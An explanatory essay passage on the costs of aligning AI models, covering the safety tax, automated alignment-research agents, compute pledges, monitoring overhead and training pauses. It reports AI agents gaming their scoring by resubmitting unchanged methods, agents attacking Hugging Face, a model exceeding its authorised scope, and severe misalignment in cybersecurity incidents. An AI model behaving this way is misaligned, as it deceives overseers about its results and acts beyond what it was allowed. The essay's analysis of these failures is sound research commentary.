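Researchers still disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as inevitable and reports that even the best remedies, such as merging the weights of models, left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. That seems right, since the same model lost either 39 points or 9, depending on who had phrased the training examples.

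### Automated alignment researchers

Labour could become much cheaper if AI systems did the research. Anthropic's first study of this kind, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), dealt with supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. In August 2026, a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether such agents could correct ten common faults: sycophancy, jailbreaks (adversarial prompts that get round a model's refusals), prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

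For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, training for about 30 minutes on one H200 processor. It then saw the model's scores on three to five safety tests and tried again. The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly reduced the model's general ability.

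Each method was scored on each test by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero, so the agents had to make progress on every test. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

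For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them. The geometric mean also penalizes first drafts heavily, since one bad test result can cancel out several good ones. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck in the scoring inflates it. The comparison suggests that many cheap attempts with feedback beat one careful attempt without it. This doesn't show that the agents have better ideas, although giving them a human idea to start from didn't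 help.

The costs are still very low. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Training 150 methods takes about 75 processor-hours. These figures leave out the work people did to build and check the tests, and the work of watching for cheating, which turned up in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

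Chen and colleagues also used a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The training by Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples. Two published training programmes for open models used far more. Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons.

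That is a remarkable saving, but the early version had already received some training on alignment-relevant data. The agent was also trying to raise the same score that the researchers then reported, and that score covers only the ten failures. The word "well-characterized" in the study's title limits the claim to what the experiments tested. Anthropic's web version omits that word and has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

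### Promises and payments

InstructGPT's developers gave separate figures for computation and data. Comparable figures for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are scarce, so outsiders must rely on scattered disclosures and companies' promises.

The best-known promise came in July 2023, when Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Because the promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, the promised amount would be just 2% of the total once OpenAI had ten times as much.

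That same month, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for much more. They wanted large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Nobody can easily check whether a company has done so, because the category is loosely defined. RLHF, for example, makes a product safer in some ways and also more appealing to customers, so a company could count the spending as either safety or product development.

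Grants to outsiders are easier to count. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI gave that sum to The Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, bringing the fund's total to more than £27 million. At the $150 an hour in Anthropic's study, $7.5 million would pay about 25 researchers for a year.

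Some promises have led to prompt action. In September 2026, ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to having outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that it was starting with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Monitoring is the largest recent overhead for which there is a figure. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is about eleven times InstructGPT's 1.8%, but the two percentages measure different things. A developer does alignment training once per model but runs monitoring for as long as the system is in use. The monitoring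 is needed because the developer doesn't fully trust the training.

OpenAI also lost time. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported a further pause in training OpenAI's latest models in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

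Constantin reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause. By the end of the month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The cost of a pause is hard to estimate. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, but the processors can do other work during that time. Delaying a product while competitors carry on probably costs more, and companies have no obvious reason to publish their estimates of that loss.

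### The cost of finding the remaining failures

Cheap training can improve a model's ordinary behaviour because common failures are easy to find. A developer can collect a hundred sycophantic replies in an afternoon and train against them. Once the common failures are gone, the developer has to search for rare ones, which is a different kind of expense.

By the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of random testing, a developer needs about three million tests without a disaster to be 95% confident that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million tasks. If each test is a short chat that costs a tenth of a cent, the tests cost $3,000 in total. If each test runs an agent for 24 hours at $4 an hour, they cost about $290 million, not including the cost of checking what the agents did.

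Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. Harder failures may appear only during agentic work that lasts for days, and the researchers expect that progress on alignment could then be slower than progress on capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also didn't test whether their improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4% after reasoning training, which is a reason to worry that such improvements may not last.

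Developers have no test for some failures until they happen. After the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. Those tests may take few resources to run, but Anthropic knew to write them only because of the incidents.

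Automated research could make this worse in one respect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI agents that produce an apparent solution and aren't trying to sabotage anything. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard for people to check, so the work may contain systematic errors that neither the people nor the agents notice. The developer would then be wrongly confident that the next system was safe. At $4 an hour, agents can produce far more of this research than anyone has time to examine.

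InstructGPT's developers said their approach didn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Their 40 contractors could usually tell a good reply from a bad one, but reviewers may not be able to do the same when a system writes a million lines of code or designs a drug, in which case a low price per label is of little use.

### Why a large bill doesn't prove the need

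Heavy use of resources is also weak evidence that alignment requires them. Llama 2-Chat's developers collected 1.4 million comparisons, but that doesn't show they needed that many. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, larger training sets didn't improve the scores. Some burdens also shrink quickly with a better method, as the safety tax did when Xie and colleagues had a model rephrase its own training data.

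Research costs and running costs can differ greatly. A technique may take years and many failed experiments to discover, then add only two processor-hours to each new model. Even if companies spent a third of their research budgets on safety, the alignment tax on each system could still be small. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed that share as a prudent amount while nobody knows how much is needed, not as an estimate of the minimum.

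The 20% for monitoring and the weeks of paused training should be interpreted with the same caution. Both were needed partly because developers deployed agents they could not yet rely on and discovered this late. Better alignment training might reduce both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes for models under research, close monitoring of those in internal use, and further protections after release. These measures all take resources, and a developer who could trust the model itself would need them less.
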